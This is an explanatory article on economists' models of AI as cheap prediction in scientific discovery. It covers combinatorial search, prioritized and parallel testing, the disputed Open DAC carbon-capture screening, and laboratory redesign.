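# Agrawal, Gans, Goldfarb and McHale on AI as cheap prediction in scientific discovery

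## 2018: AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, and a first model of discovery

The prediction account of artificial intelligence is an argument in economics about which things gain value and which lose it as AI improves. Agrawal, Gans, Goldfarb and McHale treat AI as a technology for prediction, which they define broadly as using information one has to produce information one lacks. In this sense, a bank predicts when it estimates whether a card payment is fraudulent, and so does a chemist who estimates which of a million molecules will bind to a protein. The account applies to science because much research consists of deciding which of very many possibilities to try.

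Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, all professors at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, made the general case that AI lowers the cost of prediction in the books *Prediction Machines* (2018) and *Power and Prediction* (2022). Agrawal wrote the papers applying this idea to scientific discovery with John McHale, an economist at the University of Galway, and Alexander Oettl, who studies innovation at Georgia Tech.

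### Cheap prediction and what goes with it

*Prediction Machines* rests on two ideas from introductory economics. When the price of something falls, people use more of it. Its substitutes, which can replace it, then lose value, while its complements, which people use with it, gain value. Agrawal used golf as an example in a later interview, Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* (2024). When clubs get cheaper, people buy more clubs and then want more balls. For AI, the substitute is human prediction, and the complements he named are data, human judgment and the actions people take based on a prediction.

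Part of the increased use of prediction comes from turning other problems into prediction problems. Banks already treated fraud detection as a prediction problem, and machine learning improved their predictions. Few people thought of translation as prediction, but a translation system now learns from thousands of professionally translated documents and predicts how a new English sentence would look in Spanish, rather than learning grammatical rules and their exceptions as a student would.

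London taxi drivers used to study for three years to learn the fastest route between any two points in the city. Navigation software now predicts that route for anyone with a phone. Because the software is a substitute for knowledge of the streets, that knowledge lost most of its market value. Millions of people who had never learned the routes could then sell their ability to drive, which turns a predicted route into a journey. By Agrawal's figures, about 200,000 people drove taxis or limousines for a living before Uber, and between three and four million drive for Uber now.

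The argument depends on the price of prediction falling, and it has. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. DNA sequencing, which got cheaper faster than the other technologies they compared with AI, did so at a quarter of AI's pace. The decline in AI's cost is fastest just after a level of performance is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

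How fast prices fall depends heavily on what one counts. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from 21,024 posted prices and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models use more tokens (the units of text by which AI companies bill), and this increase outpaces the drop in the price per token. The argument about complements depends on the price of a prediction of fixed quality, so its premise still holds on Zhu's figures, though that price falls much more slowly than on Epoch's. The flat price per task also fits the claim that people use more prediction when it gets cheaper, since each task now uses more of it. A November 2026 entry in Epoch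 AI's *Our latest work* reports that total computing capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

### Judgment in the narrow sense

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treated judgment more carefully than the other complements. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019) defines it narrowly as working out how much each possible outcome is worth. In textbook decision theory, a person chooses an action whose payoff depends on an uncertain state of the world, and the payoffs are taken as given. In the chapter, the person has to discover the payoff of each action in each state by thinking, which takes time. The bank, for example, uses prediction to estimate the chance that a payment is fraudulent, and judgment to work out how bad it would be to insult an honest customer or pay a thief.

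In radiology, a program might analyze a scan and estimate that a mass in the liver is 66.6% likely to be benign, 33.3% likely to be malignant and 0.1% likely not to be real. Someone must still decide how much a biopsy would be worth in each case. Agrawal and colleagues left open whether that person would be a radiologist, another doctor, or a new kind of specialist who combines radiology with pathology. Judgment can therefore become more valuable without benefiting the people whose predictions the machine replaces.

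Prediction and judgment are more valuable together than apart. Suppose an action yields +10 in one state of the world and −10 in another, the two states are equally likely, and doing nothing yields 0. A person with judgment knows these payoffs, but without prediction cannot tell which state holds and expects 0 from acting, so judgment alone is worth 0. With perfect prediction as well, the person acts only in the good state and gains 10 half the time, or 5 on average. Prediction alone is also worth 0, because someone who knows the state but not which state favours the action still expects 0 from acting.

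The chapter's own model gives judgment alone slightly more value. The payoff in each state is an independent draw, so with even odds the action is good in both states a quarter of the time, and a person who has worked this out can act without any prediction. Judgment alone is therefore worth 2.5 in the example. Prediction alone is still worth 0, and the two together are still worth 5, more than the sum of their separate values.

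In the chapter's summary, judgment and prediction are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult", but the formal result also shows that they become substitutes once judgment is easy enough. A numerical example illustrates both limits. Suppose there are two possible states, one of which has a 55% chance of occurring. A safe action yields 6, while a risky one is equally likely to yield 10 or 0 in each state. Let *q* measure the ease of judgment, from 0 (it never succeeds) to 1 (it succeeds at once).

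- Below *q* = 0.75, thinking takes so long that the person settles for the safe 6 with or without a prediction, and prediction is worth nothing.
- At *q* = 0.8 perfect prediction adds 0.4 to the expected payoff, at 0.9 it adds about 1.0, and near 0.97 it adds 1.09.
- At *q* = 1 the gain has slipped back to 1.0. Someone who can judge instantly can think through both states in advance, and so loses less by not knowing which will occur.

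The reversal is small in this example and occurs only when judgment takes almost no effort. In most practical decisions, prediction and judgment are probably complements.

Automation is a more serious qualification, because a person doesn't always have to apply judgment afresh to each decision. If someone already knows the best action in a given state, a programmer can write it into a machine, which then only has to predict the state. Agrawal and colleagues explained self-driving cars this way. People can describe fairly easily what a car should do in each situation, but cars had lacked the ability to recognise the situation. In their fuller model, machines handle the common states, where the right action is known, and can also handle the states that nobody can predict, where the best course is a fixed default rule. People apply judgment in the remaining states, which AI can identify but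 nobody has worked through beforehand.

Better prediction enlarges that middle and so raises the demand for judgment. It also gives people a reason to study those judgments and program them, which shrinks the middle again. The net effect on human work depends on which process is faster, which the model does not determine. The model also assumes that no AI could infer human payoffs except in rudimentary experiments in closed settings. That assumption described the technology of the time, and Agrawal, McHale and Oettl later based their argument on a wider definition of judgment that includes forming explanations and analogies.

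### The decline in research productivity

The papers on science start from a different problem. Growth economists describe research with a knowledge production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the stock of existing ideas and the number of researchers. In the form associated with Paul Romer and Charles Jones it reads:

new ideas per year = β × (researchers)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

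The constant β sets the general rate of discovery. An exponent λ below 1 allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how much past ideas help in finding new ones. In Romer's 1990 version both exponents equal 1, so a constant number of researchers keeps the stock of ideas growing at a constant percentage rate. Jones argued in 1995 that φ is below 1, in which case steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep rising.

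The evidence has favoured Jones. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity as the growth rate of ideas divided by the number of researchers. They found it falling across the economy as a whole and in particular fields, including transistors, health care and agriculture. Sustaining growth has required more and more researchers, and growth has still slowed. In Robert Gordon's figures, American total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain, averaged 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.40% from 2004 to 2014.

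Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) adopted this measure in *AI in Science* but pointed out that it is demanding. If a field has 100 ideas and its 10 researchers add 5 in a year, ideas grow by 5%. If the field later has 400 ideas and 20 researchers add 20 in a year, growth is still 5%, but it takes twice as many researchers, so productivity per researcher has halved by the Bloom measure. Over the same period, each researcher's output has doubled from half an idea a year to one. Research productivity can therefore fall, with more people needed for the same percentage growth, while individual scientists find more than their predecessors did.

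### Needles in haystacks

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, asked whether AI could counter the decline. Economists had offered two main explanations for it. One, known as fishing out, is that researchers found the easy ideas first. The other, which Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge, is that each scientist can master a shrinking share of what humanity knows. Their answer to both starts from the view that new ideas are combinations of old ones.

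With *A* existing ideas, each idea is either in a combination or out of it, which gives 2^*A* possibilities, or 2^*A* − 1 without the empty one. Three ideas yield 7 combinations and twenty yield 1,048,575. The set of all such combinations, the combinatorial search space, soon becomes far too large to examine, and most of what it contains is worthless. The model therefore converts the total into a smaller effective search space:

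effective combinations = ((2^*A*)^θ − 1) / θ

The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and governs how much of the space researchers can exploit. At θ = 1 the formula gives the whole space, 2^*A* − 1. As θ approaches 0 it approaches (ln 2)*A*, or about 0.69 for each existing idea. This is because (2^*A*)^θ equals e^(θ*A* ln 2), which is very nearly 1 + θ*A* ln 2 when θ is tiny, and subtracting 1 and dividing by θ leaves (ln 2)*A*.

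This is the simplified formula from *AI in Science*, with the 2018 symbol θ for the exponent. The 2018 version replaces *A* with the smaller number of ideas that one researcher can reach, and multiplies the result by β to get discoveries directly.

| Existing ideas | All combinations | Effective at θ = 0 | Effective at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 13.9 | 2,046 |
| 21 | 2,097,151 | 14.6 | 2,894 |
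| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 27.7 | 2,097,150 |

A twenty-first idea adds 5% to the stock of ideas. It enlarges the effective search space by the same 5% at θ = 0, but by 41% at θ = 0.5. In the terms of *Prediction Machines*, existing knowledge is a complement of prediction, because an additional idea is worth more to researchers when they can better tell which combinations deserve attention.

Agrawal and colleagues interpreted θ = 0 as the case of a researcher who starts from a combination that works and changes one element at a time, so the number of variants tried is proportional to the number of ideas available. A positive θ means the researcher goes beyond these one-element changes. They named two companies whose technology might raise θ: Atomwise, which uses deep learning to predict which molecules could become drugs, and Deep Genomics, which predicts what a change in DNA does inside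 a cell. But θ also reflects how many useful combinations nature allows and which path earlier discoveries happened to take. AI can improve the search but cannot change physical limits, and the model offers no way to separate the two or to measure θ in a real field. It also leaves out the cost of testing a promising combination.

A separate parameter, φ, governs access to knowledge, and it is the same exponent as in the Romer and Jones equation. A single researcher can reach *A*^φ ideas. With φ = 0.5, that means 10 ideas out of 100, or 100 out of 10,000, so the share falls from 10% to 1% as knowledge grows, which is how the model represents the burden of knowledge. Search tools raise φ. The paper's examples are Meta, which finds relevant scientific papers, and BenchSci, which finds suitable compounds for experiments. With 100 ideas, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.65 doubles a researcher's reach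 from 10 ideas to 20 and increases the number of possible combinations from about a thousand to about a million.

Researchers can also pool their knowledge. The parameter η is the chance that the person assembling a team has a relationship with any given researcher, and it determines how large teams become. In a field of 50 people, raising η from 0.1 to 0.25 increases the average team from about 4.5 members to 10. Whether larger teams help depends on θ. If two researchers each know ten ideas, with none in common, then at θ = 0.5 they have 62 effective combinations each, or 124 in total, and 2,046 if they work together. At θ = 0 they have 6.9 each and 13.9 together, so they gain nothing by teaming up. Better prediction therefore makes easier teamwork more valuable, and vice versa, at least until members' knowledge overlaps, which the full model allows for.

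### Why the model explodes, and how the authors stopped it

The table also shows a problem with the model. Any fixed positive θ eventually makes the growth rate of knowledge rise without limit, because an exponential term outgrows everything else in the equation. Growth depends on new ideas relative to the existing stock, so the relevant ratio is effective combinations per existing idea. At θ = 0 this ratio is 0.69 whatever the stock, and growth is steady. At θ = 0.5 it is 102 with 20 ideas and more than 52,000 with 40, so each discovery speeds up the next. A far smaller θ only delays this. At θ = 0.01 the ratio is 0.74 with 20 ideas, close to the steady case, but it reaches 102 with 1,000 ideas.

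In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues avoided this by assuming that θ shrinks towards 0 as knowledge accumulates, reasoning that the number of combinations must eventually overwhelm any search technology. Their equation then approaches the Romer and Jones form. For growth to be constant in that form, the growing number of researchers must offset the diminishing help from past ideas, which gives a long-run rate of λ*n*/(1 − φ), where *n* is population growth. This rate doesn't depend on β or θ, so an AI that makes search more productive raises growth only for a time, though possibly a long time. An AI that improves access to knowledge does raise the long-run rate, because it increases φ. With λ = 1 and population growth of 1% a year, increasing φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the long-run rate from 2% to 2.5%.

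The paper nonetheless closed by speculating that a broad change in how economies produce knowledge was a more plausible route to an "economic singularity" than rapid progress confined to information technology. By 2026, in *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues were calling explosive growth "trivial to produce" in models of combinatorial search. They considered only changes in a steady growth rate, and said that even a rise from 2% to 4% a year would count as transformational. They let the exponent θ go to 0, so that the effective search space is (ln 2)*A*, and gave each combination in it a small, constant chance of success. The probability of finding a usable idea is then 1 − e^(−β*A*), which for small values is close to β*A* and so proportional to existing knowledge, as in Romer's equation. With θ fixed at 0, AI can no longer help at this stage by opening up more of the space, only by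 raising the hit rate β among the combinations that scientists consider. This restriction keeps the model manageable, but it is an assumption about growth, and neither paper contains evidence on whether θ falls as knowledge accumulates.

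## 2019 to 2024: Choosing what to test when tests are costly

The 2018 model described scientists combining existing ideas, and it did not include the cost of testing whether a combination worked. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl changed both features over the next five years. In their later models, someone searches a fixed set of possible designs, such as molecules, proteins or materials, and pays for every test.

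*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) attributes the change to the narrower work done by the AI systems scientists were using. A focus on combining ideas might better suit an AI with something like general human intelligence. A company that wants a small molecule to bind to a malfunctioning protein, for example, already knows what molecules are made of, but has to decide which of perhaps billions of designs to make and test. Physical theory once guided many such choices. Biologists have no theory that predicts as well, so a model trained on data could help.

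This work also differs from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 2021 because it treats testing as costly. In Jones's model, innovators evaluate every available combination and keep the best. If each evaluation costs money and there are billions of candidates, nobody can test them all, so the order of testing matters.

### Ranking and screening

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022), in *Superhuman Science*, represented a predictive model by the ranking it produces. Suppose *G* of *N* designs work. The chance that the design at rank *r* works is

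1 / (1 + *K*e^(*b*(*r* − *G* − 1))), with *K* = (*N* − *G*)/*G*

where *b* measures the accuracy of the model. At *b* = 0 the ranking is worthless and every design has the same chance, *G*/*N*. As *b* grows, the top *G* places approach certainty and the rest approach zero.

Suppose ten molecules in a million work, a success is worth 1, and a test costs 0.05. A molecule picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working. At *b* = 1, the top-ranked molecule has an 18% chance and the second 7.5%, and only these two are worth testing. At *b* = 2, the top molecule is almost certain to work, and six are worth testing. If the company can sell every drug it finds, better prediction therefore raises the number of tests it wants to run from two to six.

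Now suppose the company needs only one drug and must commit to a batch before it sees any results. A second molecule then has value only if the first fails. At *b* = 1, the second molecule adds 0.82 × 0.075, or about 0.061, which still exceeds the cost of the test, so the company tests both. At *b* = 2, the first molecule makes the second redundant, so the same improvement in prediction halves the number of tests from two to one.

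A candidate drug passes through laboratory refinement, animal studies and three phases of human trials, and a company can abandon it at any point. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added screens between the prediction and the final test. Each screen rejects some good candidates and passes some bad ones, and the company uses Bayes' rule to revise its estimate after each result.

A screen might cost 0.01 and the final test after it 0.05. If the screen errs 10% of the time in each direction, a molecule with a 2% chance of working has about a 16% chance once it passes, and any molecule with an initial chance of at least 1.7% is worth screening. If the screen errs 30% of the time, passing raises the 2% chance only to 4.5%, which is too low to justify the final test, and the threshold for screening rises to 3.7%. If the screen errs only 10% of the time but the final test costs 0.20, the threshold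 is 4.1%. Fewer molecules enter the pipeline in both cases.

Such bottlenecks can also lower the return to better prediction. In the example where every success has value, moving from *b* = 1 to *b* = 2 is worth 4.25 when a test costs 0.05, but only 2.03 when a test costs 0.50. A weak screen also lowers the return. If it rejects half of the good molecules, it discards half of the successes that a better model has placed near the top. A company that expects these bottlenecks may not invest in the better model.

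Agrawal and colleagues showed this result only for cases where every success has independent value, and warned that it can reverse when the innovator wants only one success. They also suggested that AI might relieve the bottleneck by predicting the results of later screens, such as toxicity tests, or by making some of them unnecessary. For example, with the better screen above, a molecule whose initial chance of success exceeds 32% would be worth putting through the final test even if it failed the screen. Because the screen couldn't change that decision, the company would skip it unless a regulator required it.

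### Testing down the list

The 2023 paper, which the journal *Research Policy* published as *Artificial intelligence and scientific discovery* (2024), dropped the assumed curve and allowed any ranking. Its baseline is a special case of a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, in which a searcher pays to open boxes one at a time without knowing what is inside. Here each box is a candidate design, only one success is needed, and the innovator sees each result before choosing whether to continue. (Testing candidates side by side, which saves time, requires an extension of the model.)

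The method has four steps.

1. Rank the candidates by their predicted chance of success, *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃ and so on. Read in this order, the chances form a hazard function: each is the chance that a candidate succeeds given that all those before it failed. The term comes from survival analysis, which statisticians use to study how long patients live. In this model a search "survives" for as long as it keeps failing.
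2. Test down the list while *q* is at least the cost of a test, *c*. Stop at the first success, or when the next candidate falls below *c*. Call the last rank worth testing *z*.
3. Find the chance that the first *k* tests all fail, *S*(*k*) = (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₖ). The search succeeds with probability 1 − *S*(*z*).
4. Add up the chances of reaching each test. The first always happens, the second happens if the first fails, and so on, so the expected number of tests is 1 + *S*(1) + … + *S*(*z* − 1). With a success worth 1, expected profit is the chance of success minus *c* times this number.

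The stopping rule follows from the profit calculation, because each test that the innovator reaches adds *q* − *c* on average. Money spent on earlier failures is gone whether or not the search continues, so only the next candidate's chance of success matters.

Suppose a test costs 0.05 and the existing model gives the best four candidates chances of success of 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. The fourth isn't worth testing. The first three all fail with probability 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.94 = 0.778, so the search succeeds 22% of the time. It takes an average of 1 + 0.90 + 0.828 = 2.73 tests. These cost about 0.136, which leaves an expected profit of 0.085. The table compares this model with two possible replacements.

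| Predictive model | Chances, best first | Most tests | Chance of success | Expected tests | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 | 3 | 22% | 2.73 | 0.085 |
| Sharper | 0.30, 0.10, 0.04 | 2 | 37% | 1.70 | 0.285 |
| Broader | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 | 5 | 47% | 3.66 | 0.288 |

The two replacements are almost equally profitable, but the sharper model reduces the number of tests a laboratory runs per search by about one, while the broader model increases it by about one. The change in the number of tests therefore doesn't show whether AI has helped.

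Agrawal and colleagues described the conditions under which AI makes innovation "better, faster, cheaper". If the maximum number of tests stays fixed, a model does all three when it raises the cumulative chance of success at every rank up to that maximum. The broader model meets this condition. Limited to three tests, it would succeed 39% of the time with 2.48 expected tests, improving on the old model in all three respects. But a profit-seeking innovator would raise the limit to five, because the fourth and fifth candidates are now worth testing. This raises profit from 0.264 to 0.288 and makes the average search longer than it was with the old model.

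The example also shows when prediction and cheap testing are complements. A small fall in the price of a test saves the innovator that amount on every test run, so its value depends on the expected number of tests. Cheaper tests are therefore worth more to users of the broader model, who expect to run more tests than users of the old one, and less to users of the sharper model, who expect to run fewer. If the price of a test rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the advantage of the broader model over the old one shrinks from 0.203 to 0.193, while that of the sharper model grows from 0.200 to 0.210. *Superhuman Science* had allowed for this reversal. According to the abstract of the later paper, the gains from AI may not materialise without large investments in testing capacity, but in the baseline model this depends on how AI improves prediction. The stronger argument for such investment concerns the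 speed of tests, which the baseline model omits.

### The Hassabis hypothesis

The main testable implication of the model is that access to AI prediction will increase discovery. Agrawal and colleagues called this the Hassabis hypothesis, after Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, now part of Google. Hassabis had named three conditions that make a scientific problem suitable for AI:

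- the space of combinations is too large to search exhaustively;
- there is a clear objective on which to train the predictive model;
- there are enough data, or a way to simulate them.

Agrawal and colleagues added that other ways of predicting must be poor. In their model, the gain from AI depends on how much its ranking of candidates improves on the existing one, so the gain is small wherever theory or experience already ranks candidates well. The hypothesis then becomes that many problems meet all four conditions and that other methods cannot solve them.

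Agrawal and colleagues used AlphaFold as their proof of concept. AlphaFold is DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In November 2020 it won CASP, a competition in protein structure prediction. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who assessed the entries, said it had helped him find in half an hour a structure that his laboratory had failed to solve for a decade. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues still called it arguably the main proof of concept for using AI to design experiments.

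AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can predict well in a vast space, but weaker evidence for the hypothesis. A drug company can use a protein's shape to see where a molecule might bind, but someone still has to find the molecule, make it and test it. The hypothesis is about how many such searches succeed. AlphaFold is also a single case, and in 2023 Agrawal and colleagues left open whether it was a fluke.

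The data condition is hard to meet in many fields. A predictive model learns from failures as well as successes, but scientists have little incentive to publish failures, so these often stay in laboratory notebooks. Researchers usually turn to simulation instead, but that can go wrong too, as it did in a search for materials that capture carbon dioxide.

### A disputed search for carbon-capturing materials

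Metal-organic frameworks are porous crystals made of metal atoms joined by organic molecules. Chemists can vary both parts, so the number of possible frameworks is enormous. To capture carbon dioxide directly from the air, a framework would have to bind it strongly, because the gas is scarce there, and more strongly than it binds water, which is common in air.

Sriram, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery*, searched for such materials. The team, from Meta, Georgia Tech and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran about 38 million quantum-mechanical calculations on some 8,400 frameworks, using more than 400 million processor-hours, and trained machine-learning models to reproduce the results faster. The problem appeared to meet all four conditions above. Even the last seemed to hold, since an earlier search with simpler formulas for the forces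 between atoms had found no suitable framework. With the new calculations, the team identified 135 promising frameworks among 5,079 without defects.

A year later Jin, Garcia and Smit (2025), in *Correspondence on “The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery”*, repeated the analysis and reported finding one framework that met the criteria, which was not among the 135. They compared single quantum mechanical calculations for a set of structures and found that the two groups' results matched well. They attributed the difference in findings to two other causes.

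One problem was that about 40% of the structures taken from the source database carried an electric charge that the real crystals could not have had, often because hydrogen atoms were missing or someone had removed solvent molecules incorrectly. The other was the energy used for the empty framework. Binding energy is the energy of the framework with a guest molecule inside, minus the energies of the empty framework and the free molecule. A search for the empty framework's lowest-energy shape can stop at one that is lower in energy than similar shapes but not the lowest overall, and inserting a molecule can then let the framework relax further. Suppose this relaxation lowers the framework's energy by 40 units and the molecule really binds with 30. The calculation then gives a binding energy of 70, because it counts the framework's own relaxation as binding. Jin and colleagues removed the guest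 molecules, relaxed the empty frameworks again and used the lowest energy they found.

To save computing time, they left out frameworks with 500 or more atoms in the repeating unit and those with unpaired electrons, and they acknowledged that their procedure might miss the true minimum. Their check doesn't rule out every one of the 135. But the binding energies they calculated for carbon dioxide lay between 10 and 50 kilojoules per mole, the usual range in experiments, whereas the original values ran from strong repulsion to binding of 100. The threshold for a promising framework was about 50, so the search had selected from the part of the range where errors were most likely.

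This is a general difficulty for prioritized search, which assumes that the predicted chances are right on average. When someone ranks thousands of candidates by an imperfect estimate, the top of the list includes both good candidates and ones whose estimates are too high. If the two leading candidates in the table's sharper model had true chances of 0.03 and 0.01 instead of 0.30 and 0.10, the innovator would still test both, but would succeed only 4% of the time and lose 0.059 on average instead of gaining 0.285. The losses would not continue forever, because the innovator can re-estimate the chances after each failure. If ten candidates in a row fail when each supposedly had a 30% chance, the innovator has good reason to distrust the ranking.

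The baseline model also assumes that a test never passes a bad candidate. Agrawal and colleagues suggested relaxing this by raising the payoff of a true success, so that a passing candidate is still worth 1 on average. That works if the share of passing candidates that are bad is known and constant, but this share depends on how rare successes are. If 1% of candidates work and a test wrongly passes 5% of the others, about five in six of those that pass do not work. The 135 frameworks were 2.7% of those examined, so all of them could have been false passes even if the calculation wrongly passed fewer than 3 in 100 unsuitable frameworks. In the terms of *Superhuman Science*, the calculation was an intermediate screen, and the final test would have been to make the material and expose it to humid air.

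Andrew Medford of Georgia Tech, an author of the original paper, said the critics had missed the point of the research. In the Financial Times' *Meta’s AI climate tool raised false hope of CO₂ removal, scientists say*, he said the team had not set out "to conclusively identify new materials" but to try more sophisticated screening methods and find new questions. Meta said it had described the materials only as promising and in need of closer inspection, and that the authors had disclosed that some structures were implausible. Berend Smit, one of the critics, did not address these points directly but said he wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more".

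Medford's defence corresponds to an extension of the search model, in which an innovator accepts tests with a lower chance of success because their results will improve later predictions. By that standard, the 2023 data should be judged by the models they made possible, and the record is mixed. *Optimizing cross-domain transfer for universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that a model trained partly on those data did poorly on some of the interactions they covered, probably because loose settings in the calculations had added noise. Replacing the 2023 data with the team's newer dataset reduced the error considerably. *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (Sriram, Brabson and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer dataset, which contains nearly 60 million calculations on about 15,000 frameworks. Meta's summary, *The Open DAC 2025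 Dataset for Sorbent Discovery in Direct Air Capture* (2025), lists more accurate calculations and better treatment of flexible frameworks among the improvements. The open release of the 2023 data also helped the critics, who said they could not have done their work without it.

The remaining assumption is that a candidate either wins a single prize or wins nothing. Agrawal and colleagues relaxed this by letting payoffs differ, and found that innovators should often try the riskier candidate first. If one candidate has a 10% chance of yielding 1 and another a 20% chance of yielding 0.5, their expected payoffs are equal, but the first offers a better chance of ending the search with a large gain. They also allowed for cases where a candidate must meet several requirements at once to succeed. Carbon capture is closer to this second case, and some of its requirements are hard to compute. Gu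 and Li (2026), in *Humid-air competitive adsorption invalidates conventional sorbent screening criteria for direct air capture*, argue that most screening relies on measures calculated under idealised conditions, which do not reflect how water and carbon dioxide compete over a full cycle of capture and release. Releasing the carbon dioxide takes 5 to 10 gigajoules of heat per tonne in current systems, so a material that binds it well may still be too expensive to use. In July, Medford (2026) wrote in *Large Scale Datasets and Machine Learning for Direct Air Capture* that identifying useful materials for humid air "remains a formidable challenge".

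## 2022 to 2026: Redesigning research around cheap prediction

A good ranking of candidate materials saves little time if a laboratory still needs months to make and test each one. Suppose choosing a candidate takes one month and making and testing it takes two. If AI makes the choice instantly, each project still takes two months, so the laboratory can complete at most 1.5 times as many projects as before. The same limit applies to a whole economy. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues cite a calculation by Charles Jones in which unlimited automation of all cognitive work, roughly a third of GDP, raises output by only 50%, because the remaining work still limits output.

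To gain more, the laboratory has to change what happens in the other two months. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote *Power and Prediction* about such changes. They distinguished point solutions, which put AI into one existing task and leave the others unchanged, from system solutions, which change how the tasks fit together. Navigation software in a licensed London taxi is a point solution. Uber is closer to a system solution because it combines predicted routes with new ways of recruiting drivers, setting fares and matching cars to passengers.

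Agrawal, Gans, Goldfarb and McHale mainly compare AI with electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine. Many early buyers of electric motors put one where the engine had been, which lowered their power costs a little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, because owners could then build on one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. In a 1990 account, the economic historian Paul David dated the resulting surge in American productivity to the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

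Much of the delay comes from the need to coordinate changes. A factory gains little from installing separate motors or from replacing a building designed around a shaft with a one-floor building unless it does both. New systems also move decisions from some people to others, and those who would lose authority have a reason to resist. In drug discovery, for example, chemists who now choose which molecules to test could lose that decision to a predictive model.

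### Testing in parallel or in sequence

In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues added system redesign to their model of prioritized search. The innovator can test a batch of candidates at once instead of one at a time. All the results arrive in the time of one test, but the innovator pays for the whole batch even if the first candidate works.

In the earlier example, a test cost 0.05, the three candidates worth testing had chances of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06, and testing them in sequence earned 0.085. In a batch, a candidate adds value only if all those ranked above it fail. The second candidate adds 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.072, which exceeds the cost of its test. The third adds 0.828 × 0.06, or just under 0.050, so testing it would lose a small amount. The best batch therefore contains two candidates and earns 0.172 − 0.10 = 0.072.

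Sequence wins here because waiting costs nothing. Now let *d* be what a unit of value is worth today if it arrives one test from now. The two arrangements earn:

- in sequence: *d* × (0.05 + 0.027*d* + 0.0083*d*²)
- in parallel: *d* × 0.072

In the first line, each term in brackets is a candidate's chance of success minus the cost of testing it, multiplied by the chance that the search gets that far. The two lines are equal when *d* is about 0.68, and parallel testing is better when *d* is lower. For a laboratory that loses 10% of the value with each year of delay, *d* falls to 0.68 when a test takes about 3.7 years. For a company that loses half the value each year because rivals are close behind, it does so at about seven months. This is one reason to run long drug trials side by side and quick laboratory tests one after another.

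The comparison leaves out mixed strategies. A laboratory could test the first two candidates together and try the third only if both fail, which earns *d* × (0.072 + 0.0083*d*). This is always better than the pure batch, and it beats strict sequence when *d* is below about 0.85. Strict sequence is therefore the best choice only when tests are faster than the paper's comparison implies.

### Why a laboratory can stay slow

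An innovator can also pay to make tests faster. Speed is worth more when tests run in sequence, because the delays add up, than when they run in parallel and the innovator waits only once. Suppose *d* is 0.60 with a laboratory's current equipment and 0.95 with automated equipment, which costs 0.03 per search. The table shows the expected profit after paying for the equipment.

| Arrangement | Slow tests | Fast tests |
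|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| Sequence | 0.042 | 0.049 |

A laboratory that starts with slow tests run in parallel loses money if it buys the new equipment but keeps testing in batches. It also loses a little if it starts running tests one after another on the old equipment. It gains only if it makes both changes. Factory owners with buildings designed for steam power faced the same problem.

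In the formal model, a single innovator compares the arrangements and picks the best, so it would not get stuck. A laboratory gets stuck only if different people control the two changes, such as when a funding agency decides on equipment and a laboratory head decides how to run experiments. A laboratory can also stay slow because others get some of the benefit. If the equipment cost 0.05 per search, the laboratory's own gain of 0.036 would not cover it, even if the data would be worth far more to other researchers.

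Better prediction can make faster testing worth buying. With the sharper model from the earlier comparison, moving from slow to fast testing is worth 0.107 instead of 0.036, and with the broader model it is worth 0.120. Either is enough to justify equipment that costs 0.05. A better model makes the prize larger or more likely, so delay loses more value. Prediction complements fast tests more reliably than it complements cheap tests, where the effect held for the broader model but not for the sharper one.

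Agrawal and colleagues described the result as a flywheel. Better AI makes testing capacity more valuable, so laboratories invest in more of it, which in turn makes further investment in AI worthwhile. The tests also produce data that improve the predictions. But the flywheel may not start by itself, and they saw a role for public money in two places, one of which is self-driving laboratories. In these, an algorithm chooses an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the result informs the next choice. In April 2023 the Canadian government made one of the largest federal research grants in the country's history to develop such laboratories.

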